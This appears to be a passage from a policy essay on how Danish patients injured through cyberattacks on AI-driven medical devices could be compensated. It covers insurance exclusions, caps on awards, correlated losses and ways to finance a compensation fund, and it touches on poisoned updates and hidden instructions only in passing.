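Patients of a private hospital depend on its insurance. The minister sets how much each policy must cover in a year, and if the claims exceed this amount, the insurers in the scheme pay the rest jointly. The minister may also cap how much they must pay jointly. Above the cap, patients would presumably have to rely on the hospital's own assets.

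### Would Parliament cut the cover?

If such attacks became common, politicians might decide that the scheme had become too expensive. The case of Boneloc, a bone cement that let artificial hips work loose, is fairly reassuring. At least 3,550 Danes received it, and about 740 of them had injuries that qualified for compensation. Many had their operations before the compensation scheme began in July 1992, so Parliament passed an act in 1999 to cover them too. But this was cheap, because about nine in ten awards under that act were below 60,000 kroner.

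Excluding cyberattacks from the scheme would be difficult. A region would save money by proving an attack, while the patient would want to argue that the injury was accidental. Since investigators often can't tell an attack from an accident, the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. The equipment-failure rule currently avoids that dispute.

A cap like the one in the Act's medicine scheme, 100 million kroner for each series of injuries, would be easier to apply because it only requires the injuries to have a common cause. According to Patienterstatningen's *Lægemiddelskader Landstal 2025* (2026), that scheme awarded 63 million kroner in total in 2025, less than the cap for a single series. But if the same cap applied to the 2,000 seriously injured insulin users, each would get about 50,000 kroner instead of 251,000.

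Because such a cap reduces only unpaid awards, the order of payment would also affect how much each patient receives. If 200 of the patients had already received the full amount, the other 1,800 would get less than 28,000 kroner each. To prevent this, the Act allows provisional partial payments when a reduction may become necessary.

### What insurers exclude

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 devices each have a 1 percent chance of injuring their user in a given year. If they fail independently, the insurer can expect about 100 injuries a year and hardly ever more than 130. If instead a poisoned update has a 1 percent chance each year of injuring all 10,000 users, the average is still 100 injuries a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then has to pay for 10,000 injuries at once.

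Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, restricted its cyber policies for fear of losses on this scale. In August 2022 it told its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, in policies starting or renewing from the end of March 2023. The market's model clauses include health services among a state's essential services, so a large attack on Danish hospitals could fall under the exclusion.

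The attacker's identity helps determine whether the insurer pays, even though it is irrelevant to a patient's claim for equipment failure. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so the policyholder is better off if nobody identifies the attacker. If the Danish government publicly blames a foreign state for an attack, a manufacturer may lose cover it would otherwise have had.

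Older exclusions for acts of war were less effective. In 2017 the drug company Merck lost about 1.4 billion dollars to NotPetya, malware that several governments attributed to Russia. Its property insurers refused to pay, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023 because the exclusion didn't cover a cyberattack on a company with no part in a military conflict. The newer clauses explicitly mention cyberattacks.

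A patient's injury may also fall outside both cyber insurance and ordinary liability insurance. Cyber insurance mainly covers losses such as data recovery costs and lost business, and commonly excludes bodily injury. Ordinary liability insurance covers bodily injury but often excludes cyberattacks.

Some insurers now want to exclude AI altogether. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Unlike an exclusion for state-backed attacks, an AI exclusion applies regardless of who the attacker was or whether there was an attack. Nobody has to investigate either question to apply it, but the policyholder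 is left without cover.

Other insurers have begun to cover AI risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. Such a policy suits a poisoned update that makes thousands of answers worse, but not an instruction hidden in one letter, which would hardly change the system's average performance. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a security standard and audits. This combination could also help prevent attacks, because an insurer that has to pay for the harm has good reason to look for weaknesses before it sells a policy.

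The exclusions wouldn't affect the hospital patient if her region pays from its own budget. Patients at private hospitals also have some protection, because the minister sets minimum terms for the hospitals' treatment-injury insurance and could forbid such exclusions. The woman who bought her own insulin device is more exposed. The manufacturer owes her compensation even if its insurance excludes the claim, but a small company without cover may be unable to pay.

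### Ways to finance a fund

A fund could pay when neither the manufacturer nor an insurer does. Taxes are the simplest way to finance it. The Danish state already compensates people injured by medicines, and it can borrow money after a disaster. But taxpayers would bear the loss, and developers would have no additional reason to protect their systems. The 2024 directive also discourages using public money for such schemes.

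A levy would make the industry pay. The United States finances compensation for vaccine injuries by taxing each vaccine dose 75 cents for every disease it prevents. If an attack seriously injured 2,000 insulin users once every 20 years, a Danish fund would need about 25 million kroner a year, or 500 kroner a year for each of the 50,000 devices. This seems affordable, but the attack might come in the first year, when the fund had collected only 25 of the 502 million kroner it needed, so the state would have to guarantee the rest.

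A flat levy also charges careful manufacturers as much as careless ones. The rate could be higher for companies whose products attackers had exploited, but somebody would have to investigate each attack and decide whose weakness was to blame. A levy is harder to apply to open-weight models because there may be no sale to tax and the person who altered the weights may be anonymous. It would be easier to charge the companies that use these models commercially, like the one that ran the payment agent.

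Compulsory insurance could do more to prevent attacks, since insurers can charge less for well-protected systems. It also makes companies set money aside before anything goes wrong. But insurers wouldn't have to sell it, and if they refused to cover AI, small developers would have to leave the market. Legislators could forbid insurers from excluding AI, but insurers would probably accept this only with a limit on what they had to pay for a single event.

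A combination of compulsory insurance and state compensation therefore seems most workable. The insurance would cover ordinary failures, and the state would pay victims promptly when the damage from an attack exceeded the insured amount. The state could then recover the money from the industry over several years. American law similarly requires nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance, and requires all of them to contribute if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Recovering the money could be harder with AI, because reactor operators are few and easy to find, while a small AI company may have closed before the state tries to collect.
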